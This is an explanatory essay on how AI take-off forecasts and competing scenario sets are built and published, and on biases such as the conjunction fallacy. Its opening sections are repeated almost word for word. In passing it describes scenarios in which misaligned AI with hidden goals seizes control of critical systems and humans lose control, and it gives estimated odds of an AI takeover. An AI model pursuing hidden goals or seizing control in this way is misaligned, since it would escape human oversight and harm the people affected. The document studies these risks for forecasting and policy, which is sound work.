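# Publishing competing AI take-off scenarios and handling disagreement among forecasters

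## What a take-off forecast is and four ways to publish disagreement about one

An AI take-off is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Most forecasters who expect one think it will come from AI systems doing AI research, with better systems speeding up the research that produces the next ones. Take-off speed describes how long the period lasts. A "fast" take-off takes months and a "slow" one takes years. A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated milestone, such as being able to do all the programming at an AI company. Someone can have a firm timeline without having an opinion on take-off speed.

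Forecasts of both kinds come from research nonprofits, AI companies, forecasting platforms and bloggers, and they differ widely. Daniel Kokotajlo heads the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit best known for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025. By November 2026 he thought an "intelligence explosion" would come in 2027 "after all", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). In the same month, the technology writer Ramez Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the charts behind such dates badly overstate what AI can do in real work.

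### The same date and a different take-off

Two people can agree on an AI timeline and still expect very different futures. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, thinks the main disagreement about AI risk is now over what happens after we reach artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that can do almost everything a person can). A decade ago people argued over whether AGI was twenty years off or more than a hundred. Today many people who worry little about AI risk also expect AGI within ten years.

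Her thought experiment holds the date fixed by assuming that in 2028 AI becomes able to do all the intellectual work of the human scientists and engineers who improve batteries, materials, robots, spacecraft and other physical technology. She asks how many years of progress these fields will then make in each calendar year, where a year of progress is the average that humans have achieved annually over the last twenty years or so.

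On the fast view, AI that fully automates AI research improves itself into something vastly superhuman within months. Physical technology hardly advances during those months, but centuries' worth of progress then follows in months, weeks or even days. On the slow view, the feedback loop needs robots and factories as well as software, because AI has to automate the production of chips and everything else it runs on. This take-off would be more gradual, and people outside the AI companies would see signs of it earlier, but the world would still become unrecognizable within years. People who expect no take-off think AI will make research modestly faster, or just keep it going at the old pace when it would otherwise have stagnated.

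If the fast view is right, a country with a six-month lead in AI could be centuries ahead in weapons, whereas without a take-off it would be only about six months ahead.

I would not lean on every part of this equally.

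## What a take-off forecast is and four ways to publish disagreement about one

An AI take-off is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Most forecasters who expect one think it will come from AI systems doing AI research, with better systems speeding up the research that produces even better ones. Take-off speed is how long this period lasts, so a "fast" take-off takes months and a "slow" one takes years. A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated milestone, such as being able to do all the programming at an AI company. Someone can have a firm timeline without having an opinion on take-off speed.

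Research nonprofits, AI companies, forecasting platforms and bloggers publish forecasts of both kinds, and their forecasts differ widely. Daniel Kokotajlo heads the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit best known for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025. By November 2026 he thought an "intelligence explosion" would come in 2027 "after all", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). That month the technology writer Ramez Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the charts behind such dates badly overstate what AI can do in real work.

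### The same date and a different take-off

Two people can agree on a timeline and still expect very different futures. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that this kind of disagreement is now central to the debate about AI risk. A decade ago, people argued over whether artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that can do almost everything a person can) was twenty years off or more than a hundred. Today, even people who worry little about AI risk often expect AGI within ten years, but she thinks they disagree with more worried people about what will happen after it arrives.

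Her thought experiment holds the date fixed. She supposes that in 2028 AI becomes able to do all the intellectual work of the human scientists and engineers who improve batteries, materials, robots, spacecraft and other physical technology. She then asks how many years of progress these fields will make in each calendar year, measured at the average human pace of the last twenty years or so.

People who expect a fast take-off think that once AI fully automates AI research, it will improve itself to a vastly superhuman level within months. Physical technology would hardly advance during those months, then advance by centuries in months, weeks or even days. People who expect a slow take-off also predict a feedback loop, but they think software alone can't drive it, so AI would have to automate the physical production of chips and everything else it runs on. That would be more gradual, and people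 outside the AI companies would see signs of it earlier, but the world would still become unrecognizable within years. Others expect no take-off. They think AI will make research modestly faster, or just keep it going at the old pace when it would otherwise have stagnated.

The answer matters because a country with a six-month lead in AI could have a lead of centuries in weapons if the fast view is right, but only about six months if there is no take-off.

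Cotra suspects that most sceptics hold the no-take-off view, but she has no survey to show it. Forecasters may also agree on dates less than they appear to. She points out that people with the very shortest timelines often mean something milder by "AGI", which makes their predicted take-off look longer than it would from a stricter starting point. The thought experiment avoids this problem by specifying exactly what the AI of 2028 can do.

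It also measures take-off by its effects on the world, which is unusual. The classic definition, from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), is the time from AGI to superintelligence. Tom Davidson, who built an early quantitative model of take-off, calls the classic measure capabilities take-off and the other impact take-off in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*. On Cotra's fast view, capabilities climb for months before the gains appear in physical technology, so the two measures diverge for a while.

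It is also unclear how timelines relate to take-off speeds. Cotra thinks that someone who expects a slow take-off will probably also expect it to start later. Similarly, in the simulations in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), early dates and fast take-offs tend to coincide. Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind that model, isn't sure he believes this pattern. He reasons that if AGI comes late, companies will have accumulated vast amounts of computing power by then, so the take-off could be extremely fast.

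### Milestones

Because people stretch the word "AGI" so far, the AI Futures Project mostly forecasts narrower milestones. Three of them matter most.

- **Automated Coder (AC):** an AI that the leading AI company would keep in preference to all its human software engineers, if it had to give up one or the other.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR):** the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team working without AI. Coding skill is not enough for this. The AI also needs what forecasters call research taste, which is skill at setting directions, choosing experiments and learning from them.
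- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI):** an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The AI Futures Project makes this more concrete with a test: given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, the AI could fully automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States.

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) goes beyond these. The project defines it as an AI whose lead over the best humans is at least twice their lead over the median professional.

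These definitions are much better than "human-level AI", but forecasts that use them can still be hard to judge or compare. The definition of AC depends on a choice that no company is likely to actually make, so somebody will have to judge what the company would have done. Forecasters can also measure take-off between different pairs of milestones. In December 2025 Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, gave a 30% chance that AI would go from AC to ASI in under a year and a 60% chance that it would do so in under three years. Those figures aren't comparable with an estimate of the time from AC to TED-AI, which is a shorter interval.

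### Median and mode

A point estimate is a single date. A probability distribution spreads 100% of a forecaster's belief over all possible dates, including "never". The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks the milestone has a 50% chance of arriving. The mode is the most likely year. People often mix these up, and in this field the difference can be several years.

Here is an invented forecast for some milestone:

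| Year of arrival | Probability | Probability of arrival by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 20% | 30% |
| 2029 | 15% | 45% |
| 2030 | 12% | 57% |
| 2031 | 10% | 67% |
| 2032 | 8% | 75% |
| 2033–2040 | 15% | 90% |
| Later or never | 10% | – |

The most likely year is 2028, but the median is 2030, the year the running total of probability passes 50%. The milestone can't arrive before today but could slip by decades, so the distribution has a long tail to the right (it is right-skewed). That tail makes the median later without changing the most likely year. This forecaster also thinks there is an 80% chance that the milestone won't arrive in 2028.

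The gap between the median and the mode tends to grow with uncertainty. If the waiting time follows a lognormal distribution, a common right-skewed curve, with median *m* and spread σ, the mode is *m* × e^(−σ²). With a median of five years, the mode is 3.9 years when the spread is 0.5 and 2.6 years when it is 0.8. So a forecaster who becomes less sure but keeps the same median can end up with an earlier "most likely year".

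Real forecasts can be more lopsided than the invented one. Lifland's December 2025 forecast put the chance of AC arriving at 10% by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. The 10% date is five years before the median, while the 90% date is more than fifty years after it.

*AI 2027* had this problem. Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. By publication, Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved later, to 2028, and Lifland's was 2031, though the team still saw 2027 as at or near the most likely year. By January 2026, Kokotajlo's median was the end of 2030 and Lifland's was the start of 2035.

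In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), the AI Futures Project complains that several newspapers then covered the change by comparing the old modal year with figures from the new model. Some also said that a display using Lifland's settings showed Kokotajlo's view. Kokotajlo's forecast had moved by between two and three years, but comparing the old mode with a new median makes the shift look larger. The project admits that it hadn't reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently, so the newspapers weren't solely to blame.

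### Four sources of disagreement

Two forecasters who agree about AI may still give different dates because they use different **definitions**. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organization RAND, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires companies to put the machines to work.

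The same thing happens among close colleagues. In the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), the forecasters admit they were unclear about what they were predicting. The project's documentation implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns such as government intervention, but some forecasters assumed that AI would advance as fast as is technically feasible. They all now use the second assumption, so their dates are conditional forecasts, which estimate what will happen if a stated condition holds.

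Definitions don't explain all of the disagreement, though. Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training who work in the same organizations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions.

Some disagreement is over **evidence**. On 5 November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, published a report on Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, after studying internal data for about eleven weeks. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR estimated the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the gain to help from AI itself. But Anthropic redacted the most important data, so outsiders have to decide how far to trust a conclusion they can't check. Naam doubts that well-specified tasks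 are the right measure. He gives more weight to records of how AI performs on messy work inside OpenAI and Google, in which he sees much slower growth.

People can also accept the same evidence and hold different **models** of how progress works. Someone with a long timeline won't necessarily predict slow gains on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, because they may think benchmarks are a poor guide to human-level AI. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, by the research institute Epoch AI, makes this point and identifies it as a crucial difference between Lifland and Ege Erdil, who has argued for timelines of several decades.

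Modeling choices can move a forecast by years. When the AI Futures Project rebuilt its model in 2025, its median date for full coding automation became three to five years later, more because of the new structure than because of new data. Among other flaws, the old model didn't properly account for research getting harder as the easy ideas run out. Kokotajlo thought at the time that disputes over how to model take-off mattered more than evidence about the model's inputs. If he's right, better measurements alone won't get forecasters to agree on take-off speed.

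**Values** affect what people think should be done about a forecast and which outcomes they think deserve attention, but not the forecast date. Sarma and colleagues describe a government official and a venture capitalist who accept the same forecast but weigh security against innovation differently. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and thinks any plan that needs more time than that is a bad one. Somebody else could accept his odds but reject his advice, perhaps because they are more concerned about stopping useful work for a danger that might not come. Such a disagreement can be mistaken for one about timelines.

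### Four ways to publish it

A group whose members disagree can publish **an agreed text**, a single statement that every member can sign. This gives readers one position to act on, and the negotiation may remove claims that nobody can defend. But the text leaves out who doubted what, and how strongly. METR's finding on Anthropic is close to this type. Chan and Huamani mention disagreement and uncertainty within the team, alongside a shared belief that the rate of improvement had doubled. A reader who knows only that some members disagreed can't tell whether they thought the true factor was 1.8 or 1.1. Members may also be tempted to agree on something vague. Lifland says vague claims are more likely to be true, but specific ones give people something to examine.

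A group can instead publish **a majority view with recorded dissent**, as American intelligence agencies have long done. In 1950 Walter Bedell Smith, the director of central intelligence, set up an office to draft the agencies' joint assessments, the National Intelligence Estimates, and an agency that disagreed could put its own view in a footnote. This format preserves the main judgment, the dissenter's name and, in a good footnote, the dissenter's reasons. But it only separates the majority from the minority, so members who accepted the main text with 55% confidence look the same as members who were certain, and doubts that nobody cared enough to fight over don't appear.

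**A pooled number** combines everybody's probabilities into one by a rule, such as taking the average. The result is compact, and people can later score it against what happened, but it leaves out the forecasters' reasons and the spread of their estimates. Say one forecaster gives an 80% chance that take-off will last less than a year and another gives 10%. Their average is 45%, the same as if both had said 45%, so readers can't tell from it that the two seriously disagree. Pooling dates and speeds separately can also produce a forecast that nobody believes. If one forecaster expects an early, fast take-off and the other a late, slow one, the two averages describe a middling take-off at a middling date. A group can preserve the spread, and show which dates go with which speeds, by printing each member's distributions with the name attached, as the AI Futures Project does, but then readers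 have to do the combining themselves.

**A scenario set** is a group of possible courses of events, published together to cover a range of outcomes. Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, wrote scenarios of nuclear war in the 1950s so that officials would think through events for which they had no track record. Planners at the oil company Shell adopted the method around 1970 and had prepared managers for a possible oil shock before the one in 1973. Unlike averaged forecasts, scenarios keep an early date attached to the fast take-off that follows it and show how one event is supposed to lead to the next. Sarma and colleagues want governments to use AGI forecasts in this way, much as defence planners prepare for an attack without first agreeing on its probability.

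One drawback of scenarios is that they need not come with a probability, or with the name of anyone who expects them to happen. Three scenarios published together can look equally likely even when their writers don't think they are, and a future that all three leave out can look impossible. Even a single scenario that states its uncertainty up front can mislead. Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors described themselves as "highly uncertain" when they released *AI 2027*, but newspapers still treated the year in the title as a confident prediction.

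## How a set of named AI take-off scenarios is built

Most teams build a scenario set by choosing the uncertainties that matter most, picking a few possible values for each, discarding the combinations that don't make sense, then writing up and naming some of the rest. Discarding combinations involves a lot of opinion, even though it sounds like the most technical step. When a set leaves out a possible future, its makers have usually ruled it out well before anyone started writing.

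### Grids, combinations and branches

The simplest method is the two-axis grid. Suppose a team cares most about how fast AI improves (gradually or quickly) and how many developers lead the field (one or several). Crossing these gives four boxes, and the team writes a story for each. Four boxes are easy to remember, and there is no middle one that readers could mistake for the official forecast. But the writers have to decide everything else separately for each story, including whether AI systems do what their developers intend, so two neighbouring stories can differ in half a dozen ways when the grid shows only one.

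Morphological analysis can handle more variables. The team lists the possible values of each variable and considers every combination. For example, AI progress could stall, take off over years, or take off over months; one developer or several could lead; and there could be a binding treaty limiting AI or none. That makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations. If the team thinks a take-off over months is impossible under such a treaty, it can rule out two of the twelve.

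Nine yes-or-no questions give 2⁹ = 512 combinations of answers, which is too many to think through one at a time, so a team can check pairs of answers instead. There are 36 pairs of questions with four possible pairs of answers each, which makes 144 checks. Ruling out one pair of answers removes 128 combinations, a quarter of the total. Which pairs the team rules out depends on what it already believes about AI.

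A branching narrative starts as a single story, which the writers take forward a few months at a time and split at some event or decision. This format forces them to explain how each step leads to the next, which a grid of scenarios doesn't. But all the branches share an opening, so a reader who doesn't believe the opening has no branch that matches their view.

### Five futures for the British government

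The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) gives officials five futures to test their policies against. It updates a set the office built in 2023 with more than 70 experts. The original team chose five uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who has access to it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and geopolitics. The team gave each uncertainty two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030, which makes 32 combinations. It then tested every outcome against every other and dropped the combinations that seemed implausible or incoherent, which left 13. Experts voted for the five they judged most diverse and informative.

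Voting for a diverse set of scenarios is a sensible way to choose test cases, but the results are a poor guide to what will happen, because a likely scenario can lose just for resembling another on the list.

For the 2026 version, officials rewrote the stories. After comments from peer reviewers, they also separated job losses from adoption, because AI can spread widely without putting many people out of work. This split brought the number of uncertainties to six. Officials now score each scenario from 1 to 5 on each uncertainty, which allows 15,625 different profiles, so five scenarios are only a small sample.

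The five scenarios fall into three trajectories. If progress slows, AI beats humans at only a minority of cognitive tasks by 2030. If progress continues, AI matches most people at most of these tasks. If progress takes off, AI outperforms experts at virtually all of them, which is close to the TED-AI milestone.

The two slow scenarios show the benefit of scoring capability separately from access to AI. Slow Burn and Open Frontier both score 1 for capability, but Slow Burn scores 3 for access and Open Frontier scores 5. In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028 because computing power and specialised data run short and current designs reach their limits. Companies give AI little autonomy, and few people lose their jobs. In Open Frontier, a geopolitical conflict disrupts the supply of chips, and businesses turn to cheaper open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Criminals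 use these models too, and defenders struggle to keep up. AI is about equally capable in both scenarios but much more dangerous in Open Frontier, so an official who expects AI progress to slow still has risks to prepare for.

In the two middle scenarios, Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, AI can automate most of what a remote worker does. People stay involved in most tasks in Augmented Growth, while in Transformation Economy AI displaces a large share of office workers by 2030.

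In the Take-Off scenario, AI overtakes experts from 2029, the United States and China race each other, developers neglect safety, and AI systems with hidden goals gain significant control over critical systems. The Government Office for Science offers no matching scenario in which AI takes off and remains under control. Officials who work through all five scenarios could easily conclude that very fast progress and misaligned AI (AI with goals its developers didn't intend) always come together. Whether they do is one of the main things people argue about, so I'd have expected a second fast scenario before a second slow one.

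The set also lacks a scenario in which AI progress stalls, since even a capability score of 1 means systems substantially more capable than those of 2026. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, includes such a scenario in its 2026 work on AI trajectories to 2030, alongside others in which progress slows, continues or accelerates.

### From 512 combinations to ten endings

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, published a larger set in July 2025. CFG's *The future of AI* has five core scenarios (Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off), each with two endings. The scenarios seem to differ along two axes, which are whether automated AI research produces rapid gains or progress levels off into narrower tools, and whether one actor dominates or several compete. These axes give only four combinations, so they aren't enough to distinguish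 all five scenarios.

To build its scenarios, CFG started with 25 parameters that could change major decisions about AI, then cut them to nine that were as causally independent as possible. It dropped job loss, which mostly follows from how autonomous AI becomes, and a global economic crisis, which acts indirectly by making it harder for developers to raise money.

The team turned the nine that remained into yes-or-no questions with fairly precise definitions. "Automated AI R&D" means that AI agents could speed up the whole process of AI research and development at least threefold, whether or not anyone uses them for it. A "clear front-runner" is a developer at least a year ahead of its competitors. A "multilateral AI safety agreement" must include at least twenty countries or regions, among them the United States, the EU and China, and set binding limits on the development of powerful models.

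That gives the 512 combinations calculated above. CFG then describes four exclusions:

- An arms race without automated AI R&D, because AI probably wouldn't become that urgent for national security without the gains it brings.
- Unsolved alignment without automated AI R&D, because AI would then be less capable and misalignment less of a threat.
- A clear front-runner together with an American lead of less than a year over China, unless there is a multilateral agreement.
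- Powerful open-weight models without large-scale misuse.

The exclusion about front-runners is mostly a matter of logic, since an American company can't be a year ahead of everyone and less than a year ahead of China. But taken literally, it also rules out any future in which there is no treaty and a Chinese company leads the world by a year. The exclusion about arms races instead rests on a theory of how governments behave.

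CFG says it dropped the combination with harmless open-weight models because misuse matters more to policymakers and the set of scenarios had to stay manageable, "not because it is unlikely."

Applied strictly, the four exclusions leave 210 of the 512 combinations. The team wanted about ten stories, so it did most of the narrowing by judging which combinations were unrealistic, which belonged together and which clusters were indispensable. CFG admits that people will differ about what is plausible. It recruited twenty outside experts from academia, civil society and government to challenge its choices, and some of them changed the result. For instance, the draft Arms Race scenario always led to acute conflict, but after feedback the team added an ending in which the rival powers settle into a long standoff.

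The team wrote the stories year by year, and several share the same opening until an event splits them. In Plateau, a fictional company called FrontierAI stakes its future in 2027 on a training run with five times the computing power of any earlier public model. In the ending called A Bright Winter, the gains are modest, AI stocks crash and society gets time to adjust. In Decentralised Mayhem, the run succeeds, competitors copy the method, hackers strip the safeguards from an open-weight version, and cyberattacks spread. Grouping this second ending under Plateau is slightly odd, since it begins when the plateau ends.

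CFG also drew graphs for each scenario, starting from the assumption that the computing power used for the largest training run grows 2.5-fold a year in Plateau and 3.5-fold in Take-off, with growth slowing over time. The team chose these figures to suit the scenarios, so the graphs aren't evidence for the scenarios. CFG calls the graphs "quantitative descriptions" and tells readers to compare the curves with each other rather than rely on any single number.

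### One story, written twice

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027* to predict what would happen, working forward in time rather than from a grid. They wrote about the period up to mid-2025, then the period after it, and continued until they reached an ending. They then discarded the whole draft and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out a crisis, and on comments from more than a hundred readers.

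They finished the "race" ending first, in which competition between the United States and China continues and humans lose control of AI. They wrote it without aiming for any particular outcome. They then wanted to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises, and wrote the "slowdown" ending after several attempts.

I think the order in which the two endings were written matters more than the layout suggests. The race ending came from asking at each step what would probably happen next, while the slowdown ending started from a decision to write a better outcome. The way they were written gives no reason to treat them as equally likely.

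Both endings also have the same take-off in 2027, so neither covers the possibility that AI stalls or takes off in the 2030s. Kokotajlo and colleagues knew this and announced plans to award thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios. *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, from the same circle, describes a take-off five years later. Comparing it with the 2027 scenario is a good way to explore what governments and companies might do with the extra time.

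### A recommendation with rivals attached

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, whose main scenario is called Plan A. In Plan A, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, open AI research to outside scrutiny, and delay superintelligence until 2040. If left alone, AI companies would have fully automated AI research in 2030.

The project calls Plan A "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction". It recommends that governments adopt the plan, and its later chapters forecast what would follow if they did. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the story assumes America makes only good decisions, while everyone else behaves believably and cheats when it benefits them. The scenario is therefore a decent test of whether China would sign such a deal and keep to it, but not of whether an American president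 would offer one.

At the 2029 fork the authors sketch four other paths. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, a consultant's guide to the scenario, sets out the estimates that accompany them:

| Plan | What the United States does | Length of take-off | Chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI | Authors' odds that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Agrees a verified slowdown with China | About 6 years | 72% | 3–15% |
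| B | Sabotages China's AI programme and spends the extra lead on safety | 2–3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+ | Buys time with domestic regulation, without sabotage | About 1.5 years | 45% | 8–25% |
| C | Leaves it to the leading company to spend some of its lead on safety | About 1.1 years | 40% | 10–20% |
| D | Races at nearly full speed | About 1 year | 25% | 25–50% |
| S | Halts frontier progress for at least a few years | No estimate | No estimate | Counted under "other" |

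The take-off lengths and the chances of avoiding a takeover are Lifland's medians, assuming that the United States attempts each plan from early 2029. Take-off here runs from the Automated Coder to an AI capable of taking over. Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact figures but is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D. The last column gives the range across five of the authors.

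Take-off speed in these scenarios depends heavily on policy, whereas most forecasts treat it as a fact about AI to be discovered. Take-off lasts about six times as long in Plan A as in Plan D. One way policy can slow it is by limiting the computing power available for research. Larsen (2026), the scenario's lead author, estimates in the follow-up post *Plan A* that a tenfold cut in this computing power would make an intelligence explosion about six times slower, with an 80% interval from 3.5 to 8.

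The level of detail in each scenario doesn't reflect how likely the authors think it is. Plan A gets most of the document's 90 pages, yet they give it at most a 15% chance. They think the race is the most likely path, but they only sketch it. Semafor's *View* compared Plan A to a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly set aside self-interest. Judging by their odds, the authors would probably agree in part.

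Writing a detailed scenario can be useful even if it probably won't happen. The AI Futures Project argues that most AI policy proposals fail when someone tries to describe, in plausible detail, a world in which they succeed, a test it calls "scenario scrutiny". There is some evidence that detail helps critics. Tom Davidson objected that Plan A would leave the world full of "dry tinder", meaning huge stocks of computing power that developers could quickly turn to building superintelligence if the deal collapsed. In response, Larsen suggested a variant that limits computing power instead of algorithms. Critics would have struggled to find this flaw if the plan had been only that countries should cooperate.

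### The sets compared

| Set | Purpose | What varies | Period | Does it claim to cover everything? | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government Office for Science | Explore | Six uncertainties, grouped into three trajectories | To 2030, with a short outlook to 2040 | No | None |
| CFG | Explore | Pace and concentration, with nine yes-or-no questions underneath | From 2025 to between 2029 and 2032 | Aims for breadth | None |
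| *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo and colleagues) | Predict | Whether the race continues or slows | From mid-2025, with take-off in 2027 | No, it shows one of many possible futures | None for the two endings |
| *AI 2040* (AI Futures Project) | Recommend, and predict what follows | American policy | 2027 to 2040 | Covers the main American responses | Yes, a range across five authors |

### What the axes miss

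Cotra thinks forecasters disagree mainly about what happens after AGI. If she is right, a good set of take-off scenarios should separate people who disagree about that, but none of these does so very well.

The British capability axis records how able AI is in 2030, which conflates the timeline with the speed of take-off. A forecaster who expects an Automated Coder in 2031 and superintelligence six months later could choose Slow Burn for 2030, and so could one who expects modest gains for the next forty years, although they disagree about almost everything that comes afterwards. The Government Office for Science says in its outlook to 2040 that a slow patch could end in a sudden breakthrough that catches institutions off guard, but this is a paragraph at the end of a scenario, and the same scenario would still cover both forecasters.

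CFG's threshold has a similar problem. A forecaster who thinks AI will make research four times faster and one who thinks it will make research a thousand times faster both answer yes to "automated AI R&D". CFG considered a parameter called "discontinuous take-off", meaning that a developer goes from automating half of its AI research to superintelligence in under a month. It left this out of its nine core parameters, reasoning that it mostly makes misalignment more likely. I don't find that convincing, because take-off speed also determines how much a lead is worth, and two of the nine parameters are about leads.

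The AI Futures Project's scenarios branch on what people decide to do, not on whether the underlying model of AI progress is right, so neither document includes a path for a sceptic like Naam.

Some policies are also missing. In Plan B, the president ends up in control of a merged national project, but the plan also includes sabotage against China, so someone who favours nationalisation but opposes sabotage can't see what their policy would lead to. One reader slightly overstated this gap in a comment on the AI Futures Project's post announcing Plan A, complaining that no scenario has the American government simply take over the AI companies.

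The scenario makers have answers to these objections. The Government Office for Science keeps its scenarios broad so that departments can write more specific ones, and it lists several assumptions that could fail, including that more capable AI will generally lead to more adoption. CFG puts relevance to policymakers ahead of completeness and says that more scenarios would overwhelm its readers. Larsen wants many competing scenarios, some predictive and some prescriptive. His list includes a version of Plan A that starts with domestic regulation, an arms-control treaty for AI chips, and an international project modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory.

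These answers work well for testing a policy. A minister preparing hospitals for cyberattacks, for example, can use Open Frontier without settling how fast AI will improve itself. But they are less useful for understanding why forecasters disagree. A set of scenarios built around a crux, a question whose answer would change a forecaster's mind, would be better for that. Cotra's account suggests an obvious crux, which is whether software alone can drive the feedback loop or AI must first automate chip factories too. I think that could be an axis.

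### The scenario in the middle

The British trajectories are called "slowed", "continued" and "taken off". "Continued" sounds like what will happen if there are no surprises. A busy reader who wants to plan for one future will be tempted to pick the middle trajectory, or the middle one of the five scenarios.

That scenario is Augmented Growth, which has an economic boom, many new jobs and international safety standards. It is also the only one with entirely new themes in the 2026 edition. Officials added it to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities, without claiming that it had become more likely. Balance is a reasonable aim, but readers who choose this scenario as a compromise between the others should know why it was included.

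The Government Office for Science says that its scenarios aren't predictions and that likelihoods are outside the report's scope. The scenarios also overlap, and the world could move from one to another, so it would be hard to give them probabilities that add up to 100%. CFG considered including likelihoods but decided against it, because it wanted policymakers to think about each possibility and the decisions that lead to it. Leaving them out helps, because many readers would skip Arms Race if CFG gave it a 5% chance.

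Still, both groups reveal in passing some of their views about what is likely. The British group expects a few companies to go on dominating frontier AI until 2030, which counts against Open Frontier, the scenario where many companies and countries compete. CFG says that "non-disruptive AI scenarios are unlikely". Readers therefore get some idea of how likely the scenarios are, but the remarks are scattered, and readers have to work out for themselves which scenarios the remarks bear on.

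The obvious alternative is to publish a probability for each scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and skilled forecasters, asks its panel for probabilities of slow, moderate and rapid progress. *AI 2040* gives Plan C a probability of between 10% and 20%, so readers need not assume that its authors expect Plan C just because it looks like the moderate option. Those figures may be wrong, and Lawfare reports that Kokotajlo has already changed his mind about how likely policymakers are to adopt Plan A. But publishing a figure lets readers notice when an author changes it.

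The British government could do some of this without giving up its method. Its five scenarios overlap, but its three trajectories mostly don't, because each describes a different level of AI ability in 2030. Officials could estimate how likely progress is to slow, continue or take off without assigning probabilities to the scenarios.

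## How scenarios change their readers' estimates

Reading a detailed story about the future tends to make its events seem more likely, even though each added detail makes the whole story less likely. Psychologists have documented this effect since the early 1980s. They agree much less on whether reading several scenarios together corrects it or makes it worse.

### The conjunction fallacy

A combination of two events can't be more likely than either event. If there is a 10% chance that a country will break off relations with a rival, there can't be a 12% chance that it will invade a neighbour and break off relations. People who rate the combination as more likely than one of its parts commit the conjunction fallacy.

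In classic work published in 1983, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported a test of 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations. Everyone answered on a nine-point scale that ran from less than 0.01% to 50% or more.

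The average estimate, taken as a geometric mean to limit the influence of a few large answers, was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. The extra condition more than tripled the estimate when it should have lowered it. The effect was weaker in a question about oil, where forecasters gave a 30% fall in American consumption a 0.22% chance, and the same fall with a dramatic rise in prices a 0.36% chance.

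In both cases the added event supplies a cause. People can easily see how an invasion would lead to a diplomatic break, and Tversky and Kahneman thought this strong link raised people's estimates of the combination. A motive can have the same effect. On average, students ranked "Mr. P. killed one of his employees" as less probable than the claim that he killed an employee to stop him talking to the police. By the same logic, a story in which AI seizes power for reasons the reader can follow may seem more likely than the bare claim that AI seizes power.

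The higher estimate in the Istanbul experiment may have been reasonable. Each forecaster saw only one version of the question, so nobody contradicted themselves, and the mention of Poland may have reminded people of a real danger that the other group had overlooked. But this can't explain all of Tversky and Kahneman's results, because people make the error even when they see both options. In one of their studies, 96 students ranked a runner's possible results by likelihood, and 48% ranked a fast second half combined with a mile under four minutes above each of those results alone.

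The wording of the question also matters. Collins's *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky* describes the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's objection that many such biases disappear when people think about frequencies rather than probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman's own data partly support him. When they asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% gave a higher figure for the second group. When they asked how many of 100 men fell into each group, 25% made that error. The error rate fell to 11% when students first estimated how many of the men were over 55.

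AI forecasters could similarly ask readers to imagine 100 ways the next decade might go, count those with an Automated Coder, and then count how many of those have a take-off within a year. Imagining 100 futures is harder than imagining 100 men, so the improvement might be smaller.

### Why a set can add up to more than 100%

Tversky and his colleague Derek Koehler proposed a broader explanation in 1994, called support theory. They argued that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. Each description has some amount of support, *s*, which is roughly how strong the evidence for it seems when someone thinks about it. The judged probability of A rather than B is then:

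P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

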